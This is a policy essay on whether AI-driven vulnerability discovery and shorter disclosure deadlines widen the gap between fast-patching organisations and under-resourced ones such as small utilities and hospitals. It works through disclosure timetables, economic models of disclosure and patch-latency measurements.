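# Does AI vulnerability discovery widen the gap below the cyber poverty line?

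## The cyber poverty line and the life of a software flaw

The cyber poverty line, also called the security poverty line, is the level of money, skill, capability and influence over suppliers below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately against cyberattack. Small water utilities, county hospitals, schools and charities are the usual examples of organisations below it. The term dates from 2011, but the line matters more now because AI models find flaws in software far faster than people can repair them. Silvanovich (2026) reports in *Policy and Disclosure* that Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

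Suppose a model finds a flaw in a remote-access program that both a bank and a village water system use. The supplier, meaning the company or open-source maintainers who make the program, releases one fix for everybody on the same day. The bank installs it after 15 days. The water system has only one part-time operator, who installs it after 105. If attackers already knew of the flaw, or would soon have found it, both organisations benefit from the discovery, though the bank benefits sooner. If not, the fix itself may have pointed attackers to the flaw, leaving the water system exposed for 105 days to an attack that nobody would otherwise have tried. Whether faster discovery widens the gap in exposure between organisations above and below the line depends a good deal on which case is more common and on how many flaws arrive at once.

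### From discovery to installation

A flaw goes through five stages: discovery, report to the supplier, fix, public notice and installation. Discovery used to take scarce specialists a long time. AI models have made it much easier, but people still have to check what the models find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has hired outside security firms to reproduce suspected flaws, judge how serious they are and write them up. It says this human review is the step that limits its whole programme.

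The finder then reports the flaw privately to the supplier, so that attackers do not hear of it first. From this point the work falls to the supplier, whose maintainers have to read the report, confirm the flaw and decide how urgent it is. A large batch of reports can overwhelm a small project, so Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to seek agreement with maintainers on a pace before sending them many findings.

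The supplier also has to write and test the fix, though AI companies now often attach a candidate patch to the report. A fix may have to pass through several suppliers, because when the maintainers of a shared component repair it, every company that has built the component into a product must ship its own update. Tim Willis of Project Zero said in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements* that a flaw "isn't fixed when a patch is released from Vendor A to Vendor B", only when the user installs the update. To speed this up, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. Some flaws are never fixed. Casey Ellis (2026), in *Fragile Foundations*, writes of utilities that run 30-year-old controllers from manufacturers that no longer exist.

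Public notice usually takes the form of a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Its identifier lets suppliers, operators and security companies confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Some maintainers ship fixes without publishing an advisory, and operators who wait for a notice before installing anything will miss them. Once there is evidence that attackers have used a flaw, it may also be added to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs). The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep such a list, so a count of KEVs depends on which list is used. Publishing a notice is easy, but keeping up with the notices is harder. Microsoft's monthly updates fixed about 570 flaws in July 2026, 620 in August and 972 in September, according to Schneier (2026).

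The operator, the organisation that runs the software, is responsible for installation. This takes staff time, testing and often downtime, and even a rich organisation can be slow. In Dark Reading's *How Much Security Is Enough?*, Wendy Nather, who coined the term "security poverty line", gives the example of an aircraft maker that must test new technology one aeroplane at a time. In a water system, the security work may itself break equipment. Ellis warns that a network scan that is harmless in an office can permanently disable a PLC, the small industrial computer that controls pumps and valves.

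Patch latency is the time from the release of a fix to its installation by an operator. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Together they largely determine the exposure window, the period in which attackers can use a flaw against an operator that has not yet fixed it. A flaw is a zero-day if attackers use it before any fix exists, and an n-day if they use it after the fix is public. Against a zero-day, neither the bank nor an operator below the line has a patch to install, although the bank may have other defences. Against an n-day, the one with the shorter patch latency is exposed for less time. N-day exploits are also becoming easier to produce, since an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. Silvanovich writes that language models have sped this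 up so far that zero time from patch to exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior".

### The disclosure timetable

Finders set deadlines because a supplier under no pressure may not act on a report. In recent years, the supplier usually had 90 days to release a fix, and the finder then withheld the technical details for another 30 to 45 days so that operators could install it. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, if the supplier released a fix on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If there was no fix by day 90, it normally published them anyway. Anthropic also allowed 90 days for a fix, and generally withheld the details for 45 days after its release. Both gave the supplier only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw.

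VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic promised in its policy to publish details after 90 days or on release of a patch, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere promised to wait 45 days after a patch. The revised policy keeps both clauses with shorter periods. Anthropic probably means that some notice goes out with the patch and the full technical account follows later.

Both organisations are now abandoning the 90-day norm. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives suppliers 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. It also cuts the wait between patch and full details from 45 days to 30. The deadlines are shorter because other models can increasingly find a flaw that one model has found, so nobody can expect it to stay private for three months. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for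 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero will move to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the extra month for installation, which in Silvanovich's view had come to create a false sense of secrecy.

A shorter wait between the patch and the full details doesn't affect the bank in the example, because it installs the patch on day 15. The water system, however, goes unpatched for 75 days after the details are public, up from 60. An operator that installs on day 40 used to be patched before the details came out, but no longer is. These effects assume that attackers need the published details. If they can work out the flaw from the patch on the first day, the old wait protected neither organisation, and shortening it does slow operators very little harm.

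Shorter deadlines for suppliers are harder to judge. They should speed up some fixes, which shortens the life of flaws that attackers may already know about. But a supplier that misses the deadline leaves every operator with a public flaw and no patch. Some suppliers will miss it. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that some serious flaws Anthropic has reported have already outlasted a 90-day deadline. The bank can filter traffic or switch the program off for a while. The water system could also disconnect the program, as Ellis would often advise, but only if somebody there has read the notice. Anthropic says it will negotiate a timetable for flaws in software that is hard to deploy, such as critical infrastructure. As worded, the exception depends on the software and not on who runs it, so it may not cover a village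 utility's ordinary office programs.

### Nather's line and its rival names

Nather wrote the report "Living Below the Security Poverty Line" in 2011, when she was a research director at 451 Research, a firm of technology analysts. She had run IT security for the Texas Education Agency and for part of a Swiss investment bank. She had coined the term "security poverty line" by December 2011, when she mentioned having done so in *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), a post on her blog, Idoneous Security. Some accounts, among them Hughes, in *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty*, instead date the term to *Living Below the Security Poverty Line* (Nather and Ellis, 2013), a talk she gave with Andy Ellis of the company Akamai at the 2013 RSA Conference, a large industry gathering.

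The organisations Nather had in mind "can't afford to reach an effective level of security", usually because they lack IT funds. Her post explains that an organisation with little money has no IT staff, or one person who is too busy repairing things to maintain them. It therefore relies on outside firms, loses direct control over its own systems, and hands over decisions about risk that it ought to make itself. Old hardware stays in use until it breaks. Nather worked out that $2,000, a sum many such organisations would struggle to justify, would buy mostly old technology: firewalls, antivirus software, and a scanner. The scanner would list problems they could not afford to fix, and more discovery, on its own, makes that list longer.

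Nather counts expertise, capability and influence as well as money. Organisations need expertise to decide what to buy and how to set it up. Some lack the capability to carry out a measure even when they know it is right; Levy's *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* cites her example that nobody can secure the network layer without running their own network. Influence is the power to make suppliers and partners act. A shortage of any one of the four can hamper the whole effort. For example, a grant to a utility with no staff to use it buys what Levy calls a shelf of unused tools.

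Influence affects the life of a flaw because it determines who hears about it early. In a 2019 survey by Cisco, 86% of organisations with 10,000 or more employees learned of flaws and incidents from the affected suppliers or partners before the public did, compared with 60% of those with fewer than 1,000 employees. Organisations that spent heavily were also more than twice as likely to say that they could always write security terms into a supplier's contract (38% against 17%). So the bank may be preparing for the patch before the CVE appears. The evidence is thin, though, because Cisco questioned only about 80 people, and its smallest size class started at 250 employees, which leaves out organisations like the village water system.

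Other writers draw the boundary differently. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024*, which Hughes quotes, describes "cyber inequity" between organisations that are resilient and those that are not. Inequity is a property of the whole distribution, so it can worsen when the most resilient organisations improve, even if the least resilient stay the same. The security strategist Josh Corman prefers "cyber-poor", meaning poor in incentives, information or resources. Ellis, who reports the term, stresses that these operators do not necessarily lack competence, and that many have deep engineering skill but almost no cybersecurity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses "trailing-edge organizations" for those that invest little in defence, sometimes on the reasonable guess that no attacker will bother with them. This category is based on conduct,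 so it includes a profitable company that chooses to neglect its patches, though whether that company is also below Nather's line is open to argument.

### A line without a number

No agreed figure marks the line because its definition depends on what "adequately" means. In 2011 Nather challenged her readers to say what a 50-person company with an unlimited budget would have to buy to be sure of managing its risk. When she later polled professionals on which technologies a security chief needs, some named as few as four and others more than 31. Cisco concluded that there is no single right amount to spend on security. In *Buying down risk* (2022), Herr, Morgus and colleagues asked the US standards agency NIST to work out a minimum viable standard for organisations of different sizes and positions.

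Estimates of how many organisations fall below the line are therefore hard to compare. Herr and colleagues cite a survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized British firms placed themselves below it in 2019, and a finding that up to 75% of the healthcare industry was below it in 2017. The figures could differ because the sectors do, or simply because the line was measured differently.

Researchers therefore use proxies such as headcount, sector, budget or an organisation's own assessment, none of which fits well. Levy, whose company Sophos sells security services and has an interest in a wide market, maintains that some global enterprises sit below the line and some 200-person manufacturers above it. A study of small firms is evidence about the line only to the extent that small firms are the ones below it. Self-assessment also produces odd results. In Cisco's survey, only 7% of organisations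 with 1,000 to 9,999 employees said they could afford all of the minimum security they needed, against 19% of smaller ones and 18% of larger ones. Nather wondered whether the smallest organisations felt less of a target and so believed they needed less. If so, the answers reflect how much security organisations think they need as well as what they can afford.

### Four meanings of a widening gap

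People who say that AI will widen the gap may mean any of four things: that organisations below the line become less safe than they were; that the difference between their exposure and that of organisations above it grows; that the ratio between the two grows; or that the line itself rises, so that more organisations fall below it. Some of these can be true when others are not. In an example from Cisco's report, a bank that spends 10% of a billion-dollar IT budget on security and a startup that spends 10% of $50,000 spend the same proportion, but the amounts differ by almost $100 million.

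The same happens with exposure. The invented figures below continue the example of the bank that patches on day 15 and the water system that patches on day 105. At first, attackers use one flaw a year, starting five days after its fix comes out.

| What changes from the start | Bank: days exposed a year | Water system: days exposed a year | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
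| Attackers begin on the day of the fix | 15 | 105 | 90 | 7 |
| Attackers begin on the day of the fix and use two flaws a year, at separate times | 30 | 210 | 180 | 7 |
| Both patch faster: the bank on day 7, the water system on day 65 | 2 | 60 | 58 | 30 |

Faster attackers make both organisations less safe, but the difference in their exposure stays the same and the ratio falls. If attackers also use twice as many flaws, the water system's exposure more than doubles and the difference doubles, but the ratio is still lower than at the start. If both organisations patch faster, the water system is safer than in any of the earlier cases, but the ratio triples. Judged by the ratio alone, the gap widens in the one case where the poorer organisation becomes safer.

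How much weight to give each measure depends on the harm being considered and on how attackers choose targets. For a village that may lose its water, what matters is how many days its system is exposed, regardless of what the bank does. Relative weakness matters more when attackers have time for only a few targets and choose the weakest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to let attackers pursue more targets.

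An organisation can also fall below the line without doing anything differently, because the line itself can rise. Suppose that adequate protection means installing a fix before attackers typically strike. An organisation that patches in 20 days is above the line when attackers take 30 days, but falls below it if they start to take three. Murphy and Stone similarly argue that laggards will need to do more than match today's leading defenders. The World Economic Forum reported that the number of organisations with minimum viable resilience had fallen by 30%. This could be because the line rose or because organisations got worse at defending themselves, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

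A moving line also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose five organisations patch in 10, 20, 40, 100 and 120 days, and the line is at 50 days. The two slower organisations, below the line, average 110 days and the three faster ones average about 23, a difference of about 87 days. If the line tightens to 30 days, the organisation that patches in 40 days drops into the lower group. The lower group's average falls to about 87 days and the upper group's to 15, so the difference shrinks to about 72 days even though no organisation has patched faster. To avoid this, a study has to set its two groups at the start and keep the same organisations in each.

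## Economic models: what faster discovery does to slow patchers

A published fix protects the operators who install it but also shows attackers the flaw in every system that still lacks it. Murphy and Stone report that one of them exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only the CVE descriptions, the record of code changes and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now several generations old. Some fixes also point to flaws they do not repair. In 2025, days after Microsoft patched a flaw in its file-sharing program SharePoint, Chinese state hackers were attacking through a similar flaw that had no patch.

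Slow patchers therefore gain from discovery only if it prevents more attacks than it enables. Models of this trade-off give conflicting results, mostly because they leave out different factors.

### When publishing a fix does more good than harm

The simplest model is in Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, from 2004. It starts with a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it and the supplier publishes a fix, attackers use the flaw against everyone who has not patched. Call the damage the public cost. If she keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw independently. Attackers then use it in secret for a while, which adds a private cost, until somebody notices and the supplier publishes a fix. The public cost follows anyway. Publication reduces the expected damage only if:

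chance of independent discovery × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

Rescorla added up the harm to everybody together, but the result can differ between a bank that patches on day 15 and a county hospital that patches on day 90. Suppose attackers start five days after a fix is published. The bank is then exposed for 10 days and the hospital for 85. Suppose also that if attackers found the flaw first, they would exploit it secretly for 30 days, roughly the estimate Rescorla cites, and that this would expose both organizations for 30 days on top of their exposure after the fix. Publication makes the bank safer if the chance of independent discovery is above 25% (10 out of 40), but it makes the hospital safer only if that chance is above 74% (85 out of 115). Between those thresholds, publishing the fix makes the bank safer and the hospital less safe. Both thresholds would be higher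 if a day of secret exploitation does less damage than a day of public exploitation, as Rescorla expected, because fewer attackers know about the flaw.

The result therefore depends on how often attackers find the same flaws as researchers. Rescorla thought this was rare. If it were common, researchers would be using up a limited stock of flaws, and finds in any one program should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in 1,391 flaws from a public database and found very little. Among flaws introduced in each year from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear downward trend. The reading of the data most favorable to depletion gave the stock of flaws a half-life of just under three years, and Rescorla could not rule out zero depletion. Ozment replied in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that flaws in the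 operating system OpenBSD did become rarer over time. A later analysis with more data showed that the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated.

AI changes both sides of the inequality. Anthropic's reason for shortening its deadlines is that other models can increasingly find what one model has found, which implies that the chance of independent discovery has risen. Publication helps even the hospital if that chance is now 80%, but only the bank if it is 50%. AI also increases the harm from publication, because attackers turn fixes into attacks sooner. When they took 30 days, publication did the bank no harm, and the hospital's threshold was 67% instead of 74%. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a game-theoretic paper, reaches a similar condition, that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for zero-days cheaply. That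 condition is easier to meet now than when either model was built.

Some evidence suggests that fixes attract attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on 328 flaws during nine short periods in 2002 and 2003. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when a supplier patched a flaw that had not been public, but fell when the flaw was already public. The spike is bad for slow patchers because AI companies mostly report flaws that are not yet public. However, the data are more than 20 years old, and decoys cannot detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

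*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares full and limited disclosure of flaws, and finds that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and reach more of the target population. This favours waiting after the patch before publishing full details, in cases where attackers still need them.

Rescorla left out the supplier's behaviour, which deadlines can change. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how the time allowed to a supplier affects the speed and quality of its fix. Arora and colleagues summarise their work as favouring neither secrecy nor instant publication, because a planner can shorten the deadline to make suppliers deliver sooner.

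### What happens when both sides search harder

Rescorla's researcher finds one flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both become better at finding many. In their model a system has a fixed number of flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. An attacker has a zero-day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has not. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number is:

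zero-days = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender has missed

If a program has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days, because the two have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the expected number rises to 2.5. It falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they applied it to automated bug-finding long before today's models existed.

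The result depends on three simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, no new flaws appear, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of these and found that the basic pattern still held. They also suggested that automated tools might produce more correlated discoveries than human researchers do. Such correlation helps the defender because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day.

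Garfinkel and Dafoe's treatment of everyone with an interest in patching as a single defender matters more for the gap. It means a flaw is closed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, a hospital that has not installed the fix is still open to attack. The table adds such an operator to their ten-flaw example, assuming that attackers can work out every flaw from its fix.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Flaws usable against an operator that installs every fix at once | Flaws usable against an operator that has installed none |
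|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

As defenders search more thoroughly, the fast patcher eventually becomes safer, but attackers can use more flaws against the slow patcher. The difference between the two equals the number of fixes published, and it is temporary. Once the slow patcher has installed all ten fixes, attackers have nothing left to use against it either, unless someone has added new flaws in the meantime.

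Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it is useful to ask which side the offence-defence balance favours, partly because people use the phrase for several outcomes, such as how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. The table gives another reason, since the same investment by suppliers and attackers can favour defence at the bank and attack at the hospital.

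### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone object that results like Garfinkel and Dafoe's apply only to organisations that respond to threats by investing in defence. Many organisations do not, and they got by because skilled attackers were scarce and had better uses for their time, and because police sometimes caught those who went too far. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all of these protections because it can run much of an attack unsupervised, help people with little training launch one, and remove the habits and reused code that investigators use to identify culprits.

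The first premise, that weak organisations do not invest, has some support. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The figure is low, though it measures policies rather than actual patching. Not investing can even be rational. In the model of *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), an extra dollar spent on a very vulnerable system reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. Partial investment can also increase attacks by moving the system into the middle range of vulnerability, where attackers put in most effort. A small grant to a hospital far below the line could therefore be wasted.

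But Murphy and Stone's main example of neglect, the credit agency Equifax, was not poor. Auditors had told it about its patching problems years before attackers used a known flaw in a forgotten server in 2017. Companies like Equifax can pay to fix such problems once they are frightened enough, and Murphy and Stone say they usually do after an attack. An organisation below the cyber poverty line may be just as frightened but have no money to spend. If many richer companies start hiring at once, it may also lose its only technician.

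The second premise is that the cost of attacking protected these organisations. Arora and colleagues set out a simple version of the attacker's decision, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose an exploit costs $20,000 to develop, the attacker can try it on 100,000 systems at a cent each, and every success earns $100. One system in ten runs the program it targets. If 5% of those are unpatched, the attacker breaks into 500 systems and earns $50,000, which is a profit. If only 1% are unpatched, the attacker would earn $10,000 and lose money, so does not attack. The few remaining slow patchers are safe because everyone else has patched. If AI then cuts the cost of the exploit to $2,000, the attack becomes profitable even at 1%, and the slow patchers lose that protection.

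*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows the same effect from the defender's side, in a game where the defender invests first and the attacker then decides whether to attack. When an attack costs four units or more, existing protection deters it and the defender buys nothing more. At a cost of 0.25, the defender has to pay for both faster discovery and faster response. At 0.125, the defender does best to put all the extra money into response, because quick repair limits the damage even when attacks cannot be deterred. Quick repair is what organisations below the line find hardest to buy.

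*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise argues that attackers can now target niche systems that used to take too much manual work. Real attacks have started to look like this. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The agents took control of their first real system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

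Cheaper attacks may not lead to proportionally more of them. The WannaCry worm of 2017 spread by itself, so each extra victim cost its makers almost nothing, yet it collected only about $250,000 in ransom from hundreds of thousands of infected computers. If the difficulty is getting money out of poor victims, AI will add fewer criminal attacks on them than Murphy and Stone expect. But WannaCry also did more than $4 billion of damage, and low profits offer little protection against states or attackers who don't care about money. Murphy and Stone consider a different objection, that criminals hold back to avoid provoking governments. They reply that restraint is harder to maintain among more attackers, who in any case cannot predict how much damage they will do.

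So their argument is strongest for organisations that have something worth stealing or disrupting and escaped attack only because it took skilled labour. Small hospitals probably fit that description better than small charities.

### A queue of flaws and a crowd of attackers

None of these models includes the time it takes to work through a backlog of patches. Cosandal and colleagues focus on this delay in a model published in October 2026. New flaws appear randomly at a steady average rate. The defender takes some time to discover each flaw, then patches them one by one in the order it found them. Meanwhile, attackers discover the flaws too. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, exploits the flaw and leaves. The model calculates the expected number of times a flaw is exploited before the defender patches it.

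The expected number of exploits is finite only if the defender's discovery rate and effective patching rate both exceed the attacker growth rate. The discovery rate is how quickly the defender finds flaws. The effective patching rate is the rate at which the defender can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear, since only spare capacity shortens the queue. The attacker growth rate is the rate at which each attacker attracts others minus the rate at which attackers leave. The chance that a flaw is still open falls over time, at a pace set by the slower of the two defensive rates, while the number of attackers targeting an open flaw grows. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance falls, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attacks that the expected number of exploits is infinite.

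The first two rows of the table are Cosandal and colleagues' own example. The other rows apply their formula to an organisation for which AI speeds up discovery but not patching.

| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Effective patching rate | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' capabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
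| Discovery is four times faster, nothing else changes | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 12 |
| As above, but attackers also multiply slightly faster | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Unbounded |
| Discovery is four times faster, and 0.86 flaws need patching per period instead of 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.14 | Unbounded |

When both sides double their capabilities, the defender loses control. Attacker growth more than triples, because attackers attract newcomers twice as fast but leave no faster. Patching keeps up easily because the number of new flaws stays the same, and discovery becomes the bottleneck. Judged by this example alone, defenders need more AI discovery.

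For the hospital, patching is the bottleneck. Faster discovery still helps if the other rates stay the same, cutting the expected number of exploits from 34 to 12. But even instant discovery would leave 10, and the expected number would have no limit if attacker growth or the number of flaws to patch rose slightly. Cosandal and colleagues also prove that a defender with a fixed total to divide between discovery and patching does best when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate. A hospital with a long queue should therefore pay someone to install patches before buying another scanner.

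The most important assumption here is that the defender eventually finds every flaw. Faster discovery then brings fixes sooner but doesn't increase the number to install in the long run. If AI also finds flaws that nobody would otherwise have found, the workload rises and the last row of the table applies. The model also ignores how a fix helps attackers locate the flaw, so it understates the harm from faster discovery. On the other hand, the unbounded results come from assuming that attackers keep attracting one another for as long as a flaw is open. In a second version, where their interest fades with time, the expected number of exploits stays finite. All the rates are illustrative, so the table doesn't show how close a real hospital is to the threshold.

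### Exposed days for a fast and a slow patcher

A simpler calculation brings back real units of time:

exposed days a year = exploited flaws a year × (patch latency − time to exploit)

The part in brackets never goes below zero, because an operator that patches before attackers strike is not exposed. Suppose attackers use 1.4 flaws a year in software that both the bank and the hospital run, and that every fix comes out on the day its flaw becomes public. The values here for patch latency and time to exploit are only illustrative, and later sections give measured ones.

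| Exploited flaws a year | Time to exploit | Bank (patches on day 15) | Hospital (patches on day 90) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 30 days | 0 | 84 | 84 | None (division by zero) |
| 1.4 | 5 days | 14 | 119 | 105 | 8.5 |
| 1.4 | 0 days | 21 | 126 | 105 | 6 |
| 2.8 | 5 days | 28 | 238 | 210 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 days | 7 | 59.5 | 52.5 | 8.5 |

When time to exploit falls from 30 days to 5, the difference between the hospital's and the bank's exposure grows from 84 days to 105. The hospital gains 35 exposed days, and the bank, which had none, gains 14. Faster attacks widen the difference only until time to exploit falls to the bank's patch latency. The bank would probably react, though. If it cut its patch latency to five days, it would again have no exposed days, and the difference would rise to 119.

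The number of exploited flaws has a larger effect, because the difference is proportional to it. With a five-day time to exploit, a drop of a fifth, to 1.12 flaws a year, would offset the faster attacks and return the difference to 84 days. The hospital's own exposure returns to 84 days only when the number drops by about 29%, to just under one a year. The central question is therefore whether AI discovery increases or reduces the number of flaws that attackers use, which is very different from the number of CVEs.

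The formula also treats the hospital's 90 days as fixed, but they depend on how many fixes it has to install. Suppose it can install 80 a year. If 100 arrive, 20 remain at the end of the year, which is three months' work. If 200 arrive, 120 remain, which is eighteen months' work. If the hospital installs fixes in order of arrival, a new one would then wait about 550 days, and the wait would lengthen every year. A bank that can install 250 a year would have no backlog in either case. If the hospital instead picks 80 at random and gives up on the rest, its chance of skipping any given flaw that attackers use rises from 20% to 60%.

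The capacity limit widens the gap only if the hospital cannot tell which fixes are urgent and has to handle most of them separately. Attackers use only one or two of the 200 flaws. If the hospital could tell which, it would need only a fraction of its capacity, and the doubling would do it no harm. Suppliers also bundle many fixes into one update, so twice as many fixes may not be twice as much work.

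### How faster discovery could narrow the gap

Slow patchers benefit most when a flaw never needs a patch. If a supplier uses AI to find a flaw before releasing a program, nobody has to install a fix and attackers have none to study. With a five-day time to exploit, each exploited flaw avoided this way saves the bank 10 exposed days and the hospital 85. The ratio between their total exposed days stays the same, but the difference shrinks. Despite their pessimism, Murphy and Stone expect this to give defenders a significant advantage in the long run, because AI review should leave fewer flaws in each line of new code. They take no position on whether this outweighs the extra code that AI produces. If it does, and slow patchers eventually replace their old software, the gap narrows. A hospital that keeps a machine for 20 years gains nothing from cleaner code in the next model until it buys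 one.

Old software could also become safer if its stock of flaws is finite. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders eventually find nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this would decisively favour defence, as long as discovery outpaced the introduction of new flaws. Rescorla found weak evidence of depletion, but that evidence describes what human researchers could find, so it is not a strong argument against this today. If AI made the search ten times faster, Rescorla's half-life of nearly three years would shrink to less than four months.

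Slow patchers could suffer before they benefit. Suppose the wave of discoveries doubles the number of exploited flaws from 1.4 to 2.8 a year for two years, and then leaves only 0.35 a year. With the five-day time to exploit, the hospital has 238 extra exposed days during the wave and saves about 89 a year afterwards. The savings offset the extra exposure a little under three years after the wave ends. The bank breaks even at the same time, but it has only 28 extra exposed days to offset. The savings may come too late for a hospital that is seriously attacked during the wave. The long-run gain also depends on suppliers fixing the flaws AI finds.

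Automatic updates reduce patch latency directly. If the hospital's software updates itself three days after a fix comes out and attackers need five, the hospital has no exposed days. The bank, which spends 15 days testing, still has 14 exposed days a year, so the gap reverses on this measure. Rescorla argued in 2004 that automatic patching reduces the harm disclosure does to the public and so makes disclosure more attractive. Automatic patching can also help operators who do not use it, because attackers earn less from an exploit when few vulnerable systems are left. If attackers strike on the day of the fix, automatic updating still limits the hospital to about four exposed days a year instead of 126. But updates have to be safe to apply automatically, and a pump controller or patient monitor often cannot restart overnight as an office computer can.

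With hosted software, such as email or records that run on the supplier's servers, the customer has nothing to install. The supplier patches once for everyone, so the hospital is protected at the same time as the bank. If 80% of the exploited flaws were in hosted programs that the supplier patched before attackers struck, and the rest stayed on the old schedule, the hospital would have about 24 exposed days a year and the bank about 3. The difference would fall from 105 days to 21. But moving to hosted software takes upfront money and staff time, which organisations below the line may not have.

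The supplier must also be quick. Murphy and Stone note that when Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, operators of ordinary web servers could upgrade rapidly. Users of industrial controllers and firewalls that contained the library had to wait weeks for the manufacturer, and some never received a fix. If a hosting company were that slow, the bank and the hospital would be exposed for equally long, which would close the gap between them without making either safe.

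## Measurements of how long organisations take to patch

The bank that patches on day 15 and the hospital that patches on day 90 are hypothetical, but companies that sell security scanners have records of how long real organisations take. In those records, 15 days is typical for a well-run firm, and about one in five instances of flaws that attackers are known to use is still unpatched after 90 days. It is harder to tell how long a poor hospital takes, because the records come mostly from organisations that can afford a scanner.

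### Timing a patch

A scanner inspects the computers on a network and lists those that run software with a known flaw. The time to patch runs from the scan that first finds the flaw on a machine to a later scan that no longer finds it. Each record, or instance, is one flaw on one machine, so a bank with the same flaw on 5,000 laptops has 5,000 instances.

Researchers can also scan the internet by connecting to public addresses and recording which version of a program responds. These scans can include organisations that have never bought a security product, even a village water system if its remote-access program is online. But the scans cover only machines that face the internet, and researchers cannot always identify the version or the machine's owner.

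Neither method quite measures patch latency, which starts when the supplier releases the fix. Scanners count from detection, which may come much later if nobody was scanning the machine. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), from Qualys, one of the large scanning companies, also counts from the date CISA adds the flaw to its KEV list, which is sometimes years after the fix came out.

Unfixed flaws cause a bigger problem, because the average time to fix leaves them out. Suppose a hospital has ten flaws, fixes six of them in ten days each and never fixes the other four. Its average is ten days. If it had fixed the last four after 200 days, the average would be 86 days, so leaving them unfixed makes the hospital look faster. A survival curve avoids this by showing what share of all instances is still open after a week, a month or a year. The method comes from medical statistics, where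 it tracks how many patients are still alive at each date after a diagnosis.

Whether organisations patched faster in 2025 than in 2024 depends on the measure. Among the instances that organisations eventually fixed, Qualys found that the median time from detection to repair was nine days in both years, and the average fell from 32 days to 24. But the share of all instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw rose from 27% to 35%.

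The lower average is doubtful evidence for Qualys's claim that organisations repaired individual flaws faster than ever, because Qualys seems to have tracked the older flaws for longer. Of the 2024 instances, 5.1% were still open after 364 days but only 3.6% when tracking stopped, so some repairs took more than a year and raised the average. For 2025 the figures are 9.0% and 8.9%, so the average leaves out most of the repairs that will take more than a year, because they have not happened yet.

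### Known exploited flaws in 2025

The broadest recent figures are in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the US telecoms company Verizon. It covers more than 13,000 organisations and counts every flaw on CISA's KEV list that scanners found in their networks, including old ones. The organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% untouched, up from 12%, and fixed the other 58% on only some machines. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11.

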